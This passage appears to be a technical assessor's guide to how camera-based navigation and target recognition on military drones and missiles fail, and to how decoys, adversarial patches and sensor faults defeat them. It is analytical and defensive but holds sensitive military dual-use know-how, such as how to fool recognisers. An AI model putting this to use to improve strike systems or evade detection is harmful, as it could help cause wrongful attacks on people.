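HUR describes Susanin as an addition to satellite and inertial navigation. The updated Geran-4 also has a magnetometer that reduces gyroscope drift, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *GUR publishes data on new modification of Russian Geran-4 UAVs*. Used this way, the magnetometer improves the inertial prediction but does not supply a second position. In UNN's *Insensitive to electronic warfare, but dependent on databases*, the aviation expert Bohdan Dolintse suggests that a drone might use image navigation only while it is being jammed and return to satellite navigation afterwards.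 The satellite position could then reveal an earlier false match, but only after the drone had followed it through the jammed area.

Matching also depends on a stored map and usually on a rough idea of where the drone is. *SatFix* (2026) finds a drone's position from a single slanted view and a satellite picture of a region known to contain the drone. It returns a position on that picture even if a spoofed satellite navigation signal led the software to load the wrong region.

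### Conditions that cause false or missing matches

Ordinary cameras capture less detail in the dark. UNN, citing the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, says the Geran's system performs noticeably worse at night without extra lighting or special image processing. Stanovych (2026), in *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground*, reports that Beskrestnov warned Ukraine might have to turn off road lights if camera-guided drones attacked in large numbers at night. Dolintse thinks this would not work against thermal sensors, which register heat. The two men may have different sensors in mind, and the descriptions of Susanin mention only an optical one.

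Thermal cameras pose a different problem because their images look unlike the daylight photographs in the map. *Structure-Aware Matching for Robust UAV Thermal-to-Satellite Geo-Localization* (2026) proposes matching the two by structures that appear in both.

When thick cloud hides the ground, software that recognises this can navigate for a time without image matching. Fog that leaves part of the ground visible is more likely to cause a false match. *Satellite-Free Training for Drone-View Geo-Localization* (2026) shows examples with artificial fog, snow and over-exposure in which other methods often chose a plausible satellite picture of the wrong place. The paper's own method found the right place in those examples but failed in others with fog and snow together. Because the examples were selected, they cannot be used to estimate how often such errors happen.

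Snow hides the colours and edges that appear in a summer photograph. *Road Similarity-Based BEV-Satellite Image Matching for UGV Localization* (2025) measured the effect with a ground vehicle on 5.2 kilometres of summer and winter driving. Direct colour matching had an error of 8.4 metres in summer and 18.6 metres in winter. Matching only the shape of the roads reduced the winter error to 3.8 metres, but this method would not help a drone over forest.

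Open water has no fixed features to match, and visual odometry can fail there too because the waves themselves move. Land can be nearly as difficult. *Beyond Matching to Tiles* (2026) found that areas with little structure and areas that look alike significantly affected a drone's position and heading errors in four cities. Matching a straight road can determine the drone's position across the road but not along it.

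The ground also changes after it is photographed, as builders add houses, farmers plough fields, and shelling destroys landmarks. Dhaouadi and colleagues collected aerial photographs of Berlin from as many as 14 years so that researchers can test image matching against old maps, but their main results use the 2025 photographs.

### Why a false match is worse than no match

Suppose a drone has coasted until its estimate has a typical error of 500 metres, although the estimate happens to be correct. The matcher then reports a position 1,000 metres away and claims an error of only 10 metres. The difference is two standard deviations, which is not suspicious. The Kalman filter moves its estimate by a share of

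500² / (500² + 10²) = 0.9996

of the difference, or almost the full 1,000 metres. It also cuts its own uncertainty to 10 metres. By the next match that figure may have grown to 20. A correct match now differs from the estimate by 1,000 metres, which is 45 standard deviations, and the filter rejects it.

The false match moves the drone off course and also makes the cross-check reject the evidence that could correct the error. Without a match, the drone's uncertainty would have remained large but accurate, and it would have accepted the next correct position. To recover, the software needs an older estimate that the match did not affect, like the separate inertial tracks in the Illinois group's spoofing monitor.

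### Benchmarks and flight tests in 2025 and 2026

A method can have a low typical error and still produce a few very bad matches. Dhaouadi and colleagues tested OrthoLoC, an earlier method that matches each picture separately, on the real drone footage. Half of its position estimates were within 1.3 metres of the true position, and 94 per cent of its estimates were within 2 metres and 2 degrees. But its root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight, was 38 metres. If the other 6 per cent caused nearly all of that error, they were typically about 150 metres off.

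OrthoTrack, the paper's own system, reduced the root-mean-square error to 1.5 metres. It matches only about 1 per cent of frames against the map and follows the same points through the frames in between, which filters out isolated false matches. Without repeated map matches, the error was 103 metres.

| Test | Data | Error | What made it easier than a long flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| OrthoLoC, tested by Dhaouadi and colleagues | Real footage from Armenia and Hong Kong | Median 1.3 m, root mean square 38 m | The method received an approximate position |
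| OrthoTrack | The same footage | Median 1.4 m, root mean square 1.5 m | The map came from the dataset's own 3D model |
| *Road Similarity-Based BEV-Satellite Image Matching* | 5.2 km by ground vehicle, summer and winter | Colour matching 8.4 m in summer, 18.6 m in winter | The vehicle drove on roads |

The ground vehicle's errors are not directly comparable with the drones' because the tests used different views and maps. OrthoTrack ran on a data-centre graphics processor that a small drone could hardly carry.

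Results in the air have been mixed. Nine teams entered the German competition, which required flight below 25 metres. Some matched camera pictures to satellite images, which *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* calls highly unreliable at such heights. Camera pictures taken that low show walls and the sides of trees, while satellite images show roofs and treetops. Only three teams flew more than 100 metres autonomously. The winners matched heights measured by laser, which reduced the error on their worst flight from 53 to 7 metres but slightly increased it on two flights where the odometry was already good.

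Neither these tests nor the camera-guided flight at Jammertest 2025 gives a failure rate for a long flight through cloud, snow or darkness. *PASS* (2026), a simulator for camera-guided landings, exists partly because engineers cannot create bad visibility and rare failures at will in flight tests.

### Checks on a match

The software can first check whether the matched points fit together geometrically, by requiring a minimum number of pairs that are spread across the picture and agree on one camera position. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts the RAIM test from satellite receivers for this purpose. A network estimates the position of several points in the picture and an uncertainty for each, and a chi-squared test checks whether the estimates are consistent. As with the satellite cross-check, uncertainties that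 are too small cause frequent false alarms.

Image matching also shares RAIM's weakness, because points from a look-alike village can fit together as well as points from the right one. *Breaking Déjà Vu* (2026) warns that repeated structures can pass geometric checks, and proposes a separate model that reasons about images and text to check each match. This model may make different mistakes from the matcher, but if it is given the same foggy picture, its errors will not be fully independent.

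Scores for rival places provide more information than the best score alone. *Through the Lens of Doubt* (2025) calculates confidence from how far the best candidate stands out. In the earlier example, 0.96 against 0.94 would be a weak match despite the high score. *Exploiting Structure-from-Motion for Robust Vision-Based Map Matching for Aircraft Surface Movement* (2026) examines how the fit changes around the best position on an airport map. A painted line produces a row of equally good positions, and a bad match can produce a similar fit across positions, with no clear best one. But people identified these patterns by eye, and the paper has no automatic test for them.

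The next check compares the position from the image match with the inertial prediction. It works well soon after the last good position but becomes less useful as inertial drift grows. A tactical-grade inertial unit drifts by about 100 metres in 3.3 minutes, so a false match 2 kilometres away is obvious. After 17 minutes the drift is about 10 kilometres, and the same false match looks plausible.

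Comparing successive matches avoids part of this problem. Even a drone that has lost its position can accurately measure how far it moved in the last few seconds, and two correct matches should lie that far apart. The drone can then abstain (report no position) unless enough matches agree.

### The vote on the Tomahawk missile

Cruise missiles used terrain and image matching to navigate long before learned matching. *Terrain Contour Matching (TERCOM)* (Golden, 1980) dates the idea of correcting inertial guidance by matching terrain heights to the late 1950s. The Tomahawk later added a camera system, DSMAC, which matched pictures of selected places along the route.

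*Image Processing for Tomahawk Scene Matching* (Irani and Christ, 1994) describes the voting scheme in an early version of Tomahawk's scene matching. The missile took at least three pictures over each mapped scene and matched each one separately. It then checked whether the distances between the three resulting positions fitted its speed, height and attitude. If at least two positions were consistent, it used the one with the best image match. Otherwise it made no correction and continued on inertial guidance.

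Suppose each of three pictures has a 10 per cent chance of matching the wrong place, and two wrong places fit the missile's movement by chance once in 400 cases. If the errors are independent, at least two pictures are right in 97 per cent of votes, and the missile accepts a false position about once in 13,000 votes, compared with once in ten if it relied on a single picture. But all three pictures use the same map, so if its coordinates are wrong, the vote will confirm the error.

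A later version added up the match scores from all the pictures after allowing for the missile's movement, so the true position could stand out even when no single picture showed it. Irani and Christ call this version far superior, though they worked for the laboratory that invented it.

Before a Tomahawk flight, analysts chose each scene for the missile to match, forecast how reliably it would match, and allowed for shadows and seasonal foliage. A cheap drone may lack this help. If it matches ordinary satellite pictures all along its route, it will cross places that the analysts would have rejected.

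### Choosing the match threshold

Every method needs a threshold score below which the drone ignores a match. Raising the threshold reduces the number of false matches the drone accepts, but also the number of correct ones. In an invented example, a drone with a threshold of 0.80 accepts a correct match in 70 per cent of attempts and a false one in 5 per cent. At 0.90 the shares are 30 and 0.5 per cent, and at 0.95 they are 10 and 0.05 per cent.

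The drone has a tactical-grade inertial unit and a permitted error of 1 kilometre. With a realistic gyroscope bias, it can coast safely for about four and a half minutes, which is enough time for nine image-matching attempts.

| Threshold | False positions per hour | Average coasting between correct positions | Chance that nine attempts give no correct position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 43 seconds | 0.002% |
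| 0.90 | 0.6 | 100 seconds | 4% |
| 0.95 | 0.06 | 5 minutes | 39% |

The strictest threshold almost eliminates false positions, but the drone would often drift too far before getting a correct one. A navigation-grade inertial unit can run for 25 minutes without a position fix and stay within the same permitted error. That allows 50 attempts, and the chance that all of them fail at a threshold of 0.95 is 0.5 per cent. The threshold and the inertial unit therefore have to be chosen together.

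Requiring each match to agree with the previous one can work better than raising the threshold. Suppose the drone does this and keeps the threshold at 0.80. Two consecutive matches are both correct in 0.70² = 49 per cent of attempts, so the average coasting time is 61 seconds. If false matches are independent and two of them agree by chance once in 100 cases, the drone accepts a false position about once in 330 hours.

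That result depends heavily on false matches being independent of each other. Over a long stretch of similar fields, one false match makes another more likely. If half of all false matches are followed by a second that agrees, the drone accepts three false positions an hour, five times as many as with the 0.90 threshold and no vote. Matches made farther apart, over different kinds of ground, are less likely to share an error.

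The shares of correct and false matches also change with the weather and the landscape. *Breaking Déjà Vu* notes that even methods that adjust their threshold automatically rely on calibration data or assumptions about the environment. An assessor should therefore ask for separate figures for night, fog, snow and each type of ground on the route. Missed matches also come in runs. Ten minutes of solid cloud would block 20 attempts in a row at any threshold, and the tactical unit in this example can coast for less than half that time.

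## Judging target recognition that depends on one sensor

A drone that has reached the right place may still have to check whether the object below is the intended one. A learned recogniser often does this using images from a single visible-light or infrared camera.

### What a recogniser outputs

A recogniser draws a box around each object it finds and gives the object a label, such as "truck", and a score between 0 and 1. The software ignores detections that score below a threshold.

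Many networks calculate the score in two steps. They first give each label a raw number of any size. They then raise e (about 2.718) to the power of each number and divide by the total, so that the scores add up to 1. If the raw numbers for tank, truck and bus are 4, 2 and 1, the score for tank is

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + e¹) = 54.6 / 64.7 = 0.84

A score of 84 per cent for "tank" means that the picture fits that label much better than "truck" or "bus", not that the object has an 84 per cent chance of being a tank. If the object is a combine harvester, for which the network has no label, the network still divides the whole score among tank, truck and bus. Other designs include a label for "no object" or score each label separately, but their scores also depend on what the training pictures contained.

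Engineers can adjust scores to behave like probabilities. They collect detections that score about 0.9, check whether nine in ten are right, and rescale the scores if not. This is called calibration, and it holds only under conditions like those of the check. Even a change in how common the targets are can upset it. Take a recogniser that accepts 95 per cent of the vehicles it is looking for and 1 per cent of all others. If half the vehicles in a test are targets, the share of accepted vehicles that really are targets is

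0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 99 per cent

On a road where one vehicle in 100 is a target, it is

0.95 × 0.01 / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 49 per cent

The recogniser works equally well in both places, but on the road about half of the vehicles it accepts are the wrong ones.

### Unfamiliar angles and distances

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (listed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's news digest, December 2021) describes the best-known military example of a misleading score. It reports a talk by Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force about an experimental target recogniser. In ideal conditions, the recogniser did well at finding one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above. Simpson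 said that it was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time but estimated its own accuracy at 90 per cent. He blamed the training data.

This is an official's spoken summary that neither gives the number of images nor defines a correct answer. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can tell from it which change lowered the accuracy. Military Times later described the 25 per cent as accuracy in real conditions, but Simpson was talking about a test.

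In a newer experiment, Taparia, Ngu and colleagues (2025, *VLC Fusion*) separated their training and test data by distance alone. They trained networks on paired visible and infrared recordings of military vehicles at 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 metres, and tested them at 1,500, 2,500, 3,500 and 4,500 metres. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which combines the share of targets found with the share of detections that are right, and has a maximum of 100. A conventional network using both sensors scored 57.8 at the familiar distances and 9.4 at the new ones. Badly placed bounding boxes explain only part of the drop, because a version of the measure that accepts roughly placed boxes also fell, from 87.2 to 23.6.

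A vehicle at 2,500 metres looks larger than one at 3,000 and smaller than one at 2,000, so a network that had learned the vehicle's shape should have recognised it. These networks had probably learned details of the individual recordings, such as the background at each distance. *FDCT* (2025) describes what appears to be the same database as containing 340,200 visible and 174,600 infrared frames, but only ten types of vehicle. The number of frames is therefore a poor measure of how varied the training was.

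Unfamiliar conditions don't always lower the score. In the same study, a conventional network trained on daytime and night-time driving scored 26.1 in those conditions and 31.0 at dawn and dusk. The effect of a particular change can therefore be known only by testing that change.

### Tyres and painted aircraft in Russia

A recogniser can miss a covered object or mistake a decoy for a real one. From August 2023, satellite pictures showed car tyres on the wings and fuselages of bombers at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. According to The Aviationist's *Russian Helicopters Land On Painted Decoy Fighter Silhouettes Undermining Deception Attempt* (2024), Ukrainian sources interpreted the tyres as makeshift physical protection.

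Another explanation is that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare an infrared picture with stored images. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* bases this mainly on the timing. Russia had not covered its aircraft this way after repeated attacks on the base by simple Ukrainian drones. The tyres appeared at about the time Ukraine first used a land-attack Neptune missile, which reportedly has an infrared camera.

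A year later, The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) treated the explanation as confirmed. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, had said that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying an aircraft from above when its wings have tyres on them. Business Insider points out that she did not specifically mention the Russian aircraft. Her remark is good evidence that tyres can confuse a recogniser, but weaker evidence of why Russia used them.

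None of these accounts compares attacks on covered and uncovered aircraft, so they don't show whether the tyres ever saved one. SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* says their effect on incoming missiles is unknown. The tyres would not affect a missile that flies to stored coordinates without using a camera.

Moore's main concern was the time it takes to respond. If engineers need six months to retrain a model to recognise aircraft with tyres on their wings, the other side can replace the tyres with something else the next day.

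Russia also painted outlines of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2. From directly above, a flat outline can resemble an aircraft, but it has no height, so a sensor that measures distance would expose it. Decoys can be given some height, though. A submarine outline at a Russian naval base had a fake sail, the tower on top of the hull.

A human operator may spot a painted outline that fools the software. The Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times all said that an operator makes the final decision to strike. But an operator who sees only the drone's camera picture relies on the same sensor as the software, and can't check the target at all if jamming cuts the radio link.

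### RAND's field test with a Jeep

Researchers can also compute printed patterns, called adversarial patches, that disrupt a particular recognition network. In the early 2020s, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues examined whether an opponent could use such methods to hide a valuable object from military sensors. Their study for the US research organisation RAND, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, left decoys for later work.

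In Zhang and colleagues' main field test, a drone filmed a Jeep, with and without printed patterns, from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The team had designed the patterns with full knowledge of the three networks tested. When they inserted patterns into images digitally, detection rates fell almost to zero. In the field, the patterns stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet, because its camera no longer showed them clearly. The team estimates that a pattern would need to be at least as large as a football field to work at the distances from which surveillance aircraft operate.

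One of the three networks often labelled the Jeep a building even when no pattern was in view. Two of the networks were not designed for desert scenes, so unfamiliar surroundings alone may have caused the kind of error an attacker would want.

Zhang and colleagues also calculate that, at 30 frames a second, a pattern that worked in 99 per cent of frames would still let the recogniser identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, which they usually aren't, because the vehicle looks almost the same from one frame to the next. A pattern could therefore hide the vehicle for much longer at one angle and fail completely at another.

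For imaging radar, the team simulated small metal reflectors, which return a strong echo. Placing a reflector on each vehicle lowered the recogniser's mAP from 57 to 32, while placing reflectors at random had no effect. Retraining on images that included reflectors raised the score back to 56. Retraining can remove a known weakness, but as Moore's example shows, the opponent may have changed the method by then.

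The study concludes that patterns designed to hide objects are less of a risk to the US military than academic research implies, and that an opponent often has cheaper and more effective means. The field test supports this for distant surveillance, but it is less reassuring for a small drone that approaches its target, because at close range the camera can resolve a pattern of ordinary size.

### Three ways to combine sensors

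The usual proposal for all these weaknesses is to add a second kind of sensor. Engineers can combine the two at three stages:

- A network that merges raw inputs receives the pictures stacked on top of one another, like the colour layers of a photograph.
- A network that merges features first turns each picture into its own set of numbers, then combines the numbers and makes one decision.
- Separate recognisers each produce their own boxes, labels and scores, and a simple rule combines the results.

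In *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared how well three cameras on a drone detect camouflaged vehicles. They used an infrared camera, a multispectral camera that splits light into 25 bands, and a polarisation camera, which registers how surfaces change the orientation of light waves. The dataset has 3,726 sets of pictures, and no vehicle fills more than 0.03 per cent of a picture.

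| Design | mAP | Share of detections that were right | Share of vehicles found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared alone | 73.1 | 87% | 52% |
| Multispectral alone | 75.7 | 92% | 59% |
| Polarisation alone | 77.2 | 92% | 62% |
| Raw inputs merged | 78.3 | 92% | 64% |
| Features merged (three networks) | 73.4–77.1 | 84–97% | 49–68% |
| Separate recognisers with a vote | 82.7 | 90% | 70% |

Separate recognisers did best, and none of the networks that merged features beat the polarisation camera on its own. The comparison may be unfair to those networks, because most earlier methods of this kind are designed for two precisely aligned pictures, and this dataset has three that are only roughly aligned. Wang and colleagues also collected the data and designed the winning method. They also report a 5.7 per cent gain over earlier methods on a public dataset of colour, depth and infrared pictures.

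They say that voting reduces false alarms, but a slightly smaller share of its detections was correct than with the polarisation or multispectral camera alone. It did find more vehicles. One reason may be that, although at least two recognisers must normally agree, a detection by one is enough if it scores above 0.75. A convincing decoy could produce such a score in one camera, and the decision would then depend on a single sensor again.

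### What different voting rules achieve

The best rule depends on whether missing a target or accepting a false one is worse. In the invented example below, each recogniser finds 80 per cent of targets and accepts 5 per cent of look-alikes, and their errors are independent. The last two columns add a decoy that always fools one sensor and camouflage that always hides the target from one sensor.

| Rule | Finds an ordinary target | Accepts a look-alike | Accepts the decoy | Finds the camouflaged target |
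|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 80% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| Either of two | 96% | 10% | 100% | 80% |
| Both of two | 64% | 0.25% | 5% | 0% |
| Two of three | 90% | 0.7% | 10% | 64% |

A second sensor therefore helps against decoys only if the rule requires both sensors to agree, and against camouflage only if a detection by either one is enough. Requiring agreement is safer for a decision that could harm the wrong people, because hiding from one sensor then causes a missed target rather than a false one. Three sensors give a better compromise but add weight and use more power. As with navigation channels, shared causes of error would make all these figures worse.

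Voting can also fail when software discards what it has recorded about an object. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. From the official accident report, Zhang and colleagues conclude that two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of her at least six times and discarded the record of her movement each time, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Zhang and colleagues recommend that software track every object continuously, even when its classification changes.

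### When one false input defeats a fused network

In a network that merges features, a false input can outweigh a correct one. For example, a network might add a number from the camera to a number from the lidar and report an object if the sum is positive. A pedestrian normally produces +0.8 from each. If a printed pattern pushes the camera's number to −5, the sum is −4.2, and the network misses the pedestrian even though the lidar measured them correctly. If each sensor has its own recogniser, the camera's score can fall no lower than 0, and the voting rule can still use the lidar's high score. Real networks are far more complicated, but many have no fixed limit on how much one sensor can contribute.

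*Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) showed the effect on six camera-lidar networks for self-driving cars by altering only the camera pictures. A pattern attached to an object lowered its average detection score from 0.73 to 0.16, a loss of 79 per cent. A camera-only network lost 90 per cent in the same test, so the lidar gave only slight protection.

A pattern on the road, meant to hide every object near it, was much less reliable. It reduced one network's mAP from 82 to 35 and another's from 89 to 55, but had almost no effect on the other four. The two vulnerable networks responded to changes anywhere in the picture, while the others responded mainly to changes on the objects themselves. Knowing whether a system merges features is therefore not enough to predict how it will fail.

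Most of these tests were digital. In a physical test, Cheng and colleagues photographed real pedestrians with a printed pattern and put the photographs into 30 recorded scenes, keeping the original lidar data. The pedestrians' average score fell from 0.67 to 0.22. No vehicle drove towards the pattern, so the test didn't show how long the effect would last as the view changed.

The older evidence on which design resists attack best is divided. *Audio-Visual Event Recognition through the lens of Adversary* (2020) applied equally strong interference to networks that recognise events from sound and pictures. The score fell from 41 to 7 for networks that merged the two inputs at the start, from 44 to 21 for the better of two versions that merged them in the middle, and from 44 to 27 for those that combined separate results. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*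 (2022) also found early merging notably less robust. It suggests that processing the inputs separately mostly protects the information extracted from the correct input from being corrupted by the false one.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) found the opposite for cameras and lidar. Early merging was much more robust than late merging when an attacker could alter the whole image, and about as robust in three other tests. Both designs withstood attacks better than single-sensor networks. The tasks and attacks differ too much to say which design is safest in general, so the assessor needs results for the system being assessed.

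### Defences against missing and damaged inputs

Many recent defences deal with a sensor that stops working. The simplest is to leave out one sensor at random during training, so that the network learns to work without it. *MambaFusion* (2026) did this with a probability of 15 per cent. The network then kept 85 per cent of its normal mAP without the camera and 67 per cent without the lidar. The paper says that this preserves essential safety margins, but these percentages cannot show that because they don't identify which objects the network missed.

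Other methods estimate the missing data. *ModalPatch* (2026) is an add-on that does this from earlier frames. It raised mAP by an average of 4.7 points when 10 per cent of inputs were missing and by 11.1 points when 30 per cent were. Earlier frames can't contain an object that has just come into view, so this approach suits short interruptions better than a permanent failure.

*Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that adding a corrupted sensor can make a network perform worse than it would with one reliable sensor alone, with leading methods losing 5 to 16 points. The paper's network estimates how reliable each sensor is and gives less weight to the less reliable one, which limited the loss under sensor failure to 1.2 points, compared with about 5 for an earlier method. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) also handles missing and corrupted data, and reports large improvements in extreme weather.

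*SARFusion* (2026) notes that many of these defences cover only kinds of damage chosen in advance or the failure of a whole sensor, and proposes choosing camera, lidar or both separately for each object. *Boundary-Aligned Contribution Routing for Robust Optical--SAR Object Detection* (2026), which combines ordinary images with imaging radar, notes that the quality ratings such networks learn don't consistently reflect how much a sensor helps detection.

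These methods handle decoys less well than broken sensors. A working camera pointed at a painted decoy of a bomber delivers a sharp image, so a network that checks for signs of damage has no basis for giving that camera less weight. Most of the recent figures also come from road vehicles with lidar, which many small drones don't carry.

### What makes a second sensor independent

Two sensors complement each other when they measure different physical properties. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the infrared camera missed a metal tank because bare metal gives off little heat radiation, while the multispectral camera falsely detected plastic tanks in woodland. These errors had unrelated causes, so one camera could make up for the other's mistake.

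Visible and infrared cameras are less independent than they seem. Zhang and colleagues recommended combining sensors partly because attacks at the time worked against only one kind. *CDUPatch* (2025) has since described a single surface pattern designed against both visible and infrared detectors, using the link between a surface's colour and its infrared appearance. Radar or lidar would complement a camera better in this respect, because paint has less effect on measured shape or distance.

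Shared software can also make two working sensors miss the same object. The recogniser in *FDCT* works on small cut-outs selected by a separate detector. If one detector selects the cut-outs for both sensors, an object it overlooks reaches neither recogniser. The system built by Wang and colleagues enlarges very small boxes before comparing them, to allow for imperfect alignment, so it could wrongly count two unrelated detections close together as agreement.

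Two independent sensors may both identify an object's type without showing whose it is. If the Latvian officer's account of the Rēzekne strike is right, an infrared camera would probably also have identified the oil tanks, even though they were in the wrong country.

### Questions for the assessor

1. How many different vehicles, places, distances and viewing angles did the training data contain? A count of frames is not an answer.
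2. How often is a detection at the chosen threshold right when the sensor, height and landscape match the planned use, and when targets are as rare as they will be there?
3. How does the recogniser respond to real decoys, covers and painted outlines, filmed from the distances at which it will make its decision?
4. Can one sensor get an object accepted on its own, for example through an exception for high scores?
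5. If one input is blank, frozen or false, does the combined system do worse than the remaining sensor would alone?
6. Which parts do the sensors share, including the detector that selects cut-outs, the alignment between pictures and the training labels? Could one change to an object's surface affect both?
7. How long does retraining take after an opponent changes an object's appearance, and who can stop the system from using the old model in the meantime?
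8. What distinguishes the intended object from an identical one somewhere else, and does that evidence depend on satellite positioning?

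## Judging whether a learned system can detect its own sensor failures

Learned components such as image matchers and target recognisers sometimes give confident wrong answers when their input is bad. Several research groups have therefore trained networks to detect bad input.

How well a learned system can detect a sensor failure depends on how the failure changes the input. Fog or a cracked lens changes a picture in ways that a network can learn to spot from the picture alone. But a spoofed satellite position or a sharp photograph of the wrong village looks like normal input. Training cannot teach a network to recognise it as false from that input alone, because the same input would be correct on another flight. The network needs something to compare it with, such as earlier inputs, the raw radio signal or another channel. An assessor can therefore rule out some claims by checking what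 data the detector receives.

### Classifiers trained on recorded failures

Engineers can train a network to detect failures the same way they train one to recognize objects. They collect recordings with and without failures, label each short stretch "normal" or "spoofed", and train the network to reproduce the labels. In flight, the network scores each new stretch, and the software raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

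For satellite signals, the inputs often include how far each signal stands out from the noise and the receiver's gain, which is how much it amplifies whatever reaches the antenna. The receiver lowers the gain when more radio energy arrives. Argo and colleagues describe how these two measurements distinguish jamming from spoofing. Both fall under jamming, while under spoofing the gain falls but the false satellites' signals stand out more. An engineer could write this as a pair of fixed thresholds, but a network can combine many more measurements and learn a boundary that no simple rule would describe.

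That boundary may hold for only one type of device. Argo and colleagues cite a study in which the same change in gain made the reported value rise on some phones and fall on others. A network trained on one phone could therefore learn a relationship that is reversed on another.

Recordings of attacks are also scarce. *Meta-Learning Based Radio Frequency Fingerprinting for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) uses two public collections, TEXBAT and OAKBAT. It cuts 60 seconds each of spoofed and clean signal into 4-millisecond pieces, which gives 15,000 examples a minute. All the spoofed examples from one minute show the same attack, so they are much less varied than 15,000 separate recordings would be. The paper reports that most learned detectors trained on one data set fail on completely unseen data, and that in TEXBAT, training on simple attacks does not prepare a network well for other types.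 Its remedy is meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from a few examples, though somebody normally still has to supply examples of the new attack.

Another way around the shortage is to generate attacks by computer. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) describes such a generator, trains networks on a large, varied set of its attacks, and reports high accuracy. Generated data can cover cases that nobody has recorded, but only those the programmers thought of. High accuracy on attacks from the same generator would show only that the networks had learned to detect its output, and real attacks are produced differently.

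Detectors also have trouble in new locations. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) developed four networks on data from one location and ran them unchanged on data from another. At the second location, the networks missed less than 0.2 per cent of the spoofed samples but raised false alarms on 9 to 13 per cent of the genuine ones. The paper's own design raised more false alarms than two of the three standard networks.

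The scores still separated the two classes almost perfectly, with a randomly chosen spoofed sample scoring higher than a randomly chosen genuine one more than 99.9 per cent of the time. At least some of what the networks had learned therefore carried over to the new location, and the fault was probably that the threshold was too low there. A recording of normal reception at that location would probably have been enough to reset it. A drone entering unfamiliar territory has no such recording, and if it made one on arrival, the recorded signals might already be spoofed.

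### Models of normal data

A detector does not need recorded attacks if it learns what normal data look like and flags inputs unlike those the system was trained on. This is called out-of-distribution detection. One method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. It rebuilds familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the input is unfamiliar. Another method measures how far a new input lies from the nearest training examples. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) cites this method in its work on camera-guided landing.

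Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information*, applied the idea to phones. Their software estimates the phone's position from Wi-Fi and mobile-phone networks, from its motion sensors, or from both. It then takes the distance between this estimate and the satellite position, along with the estimate's uncertainty, and combines them using several sets of random weights. From normal data it has stored how often each combination takes each range of values. If the new values fall in ranges that held shares p₁ to pₖ of the normal data, the score is

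−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ) / k

With three combinations and shares of 20, 10 and 20 per cent, the score is 1.8. If the last share is 0.1 per cent instead, the score doubles to 3.6. The software raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen limit.

Liu and Papadimitratos tested the detection software on driving data with simulated attacks and simulated network positions, and on Android phones exposed to real interference at Jammertest 2024. Using network positions alone, the software detected 81 to 96 per cent of false positions in the simulations and 36 to 54 per cent at Jammertest, with limits that gave false alarms on 5 to 15 per cent of genuine positions. Adding the motion sensors improved detection on the phones by up to 32 per cent.

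They attribute the gap to the test site, a village with few transmitters, where network positions were inaccurate and arrived only every 3 to 10 seconds. The weak point was therefore the reference rather than the learned model of normal data. A drone over open sea would have no network positions. The software also computes a replacement position, which during the real attacks had a median error of 31 metres but a mean error of 244 metres, because many false positions went undetected and stayed in the calculation.

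A model of normal data can flag unusual but harmless data. Argo and colleagues describe a phone-based spoofing detector that compares satellite and inertial data, and its warning signal also rose without spoofing when the satellite signals were weak or reflected off buildings. Such a model can miss a fault when each input is normal but the sequence is not, as when a frozen camera keeps delivering the same ordinary picture. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore recommends monitoring the flow of data, the surrounding conditions, and the network's response time and outputs as well as the sensor data. A check on time stamps would catch a camera that has stopped sending, and a comparison of successive frames would catch one that keeps sending the same picture, and neither check requires learning.

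### Disagreement and uncertainty

Engineers can also train several networks for the same task, each from a different random start, and measure how much their answers differ. Suppose five networks estimate a drone's eastward speed from camera pictures. Over familiar ground they give 50, 51, 49, 50 and 50 metres per second. Over snow they give 38, 55, 47, 61 and 49. The average is 50 both times, but the standard deviation rises from 0.6 to 7.7, and the software can treat this as a sign that the estimates are unreliable.

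The networks' outputs differ on snow because nothing in their training determined what the output should be. But networks trained on the same data can fail in the same way, and their outputs will also match when an input is false but well formed. Running five networks usually takes five times the computing power, which matters on a small drone.

A single network can estimate its own uncertainty if the training rewards it for doing so. For each example it gives an answer and a typical error σ. If the actual error is e, the training applies the penalty

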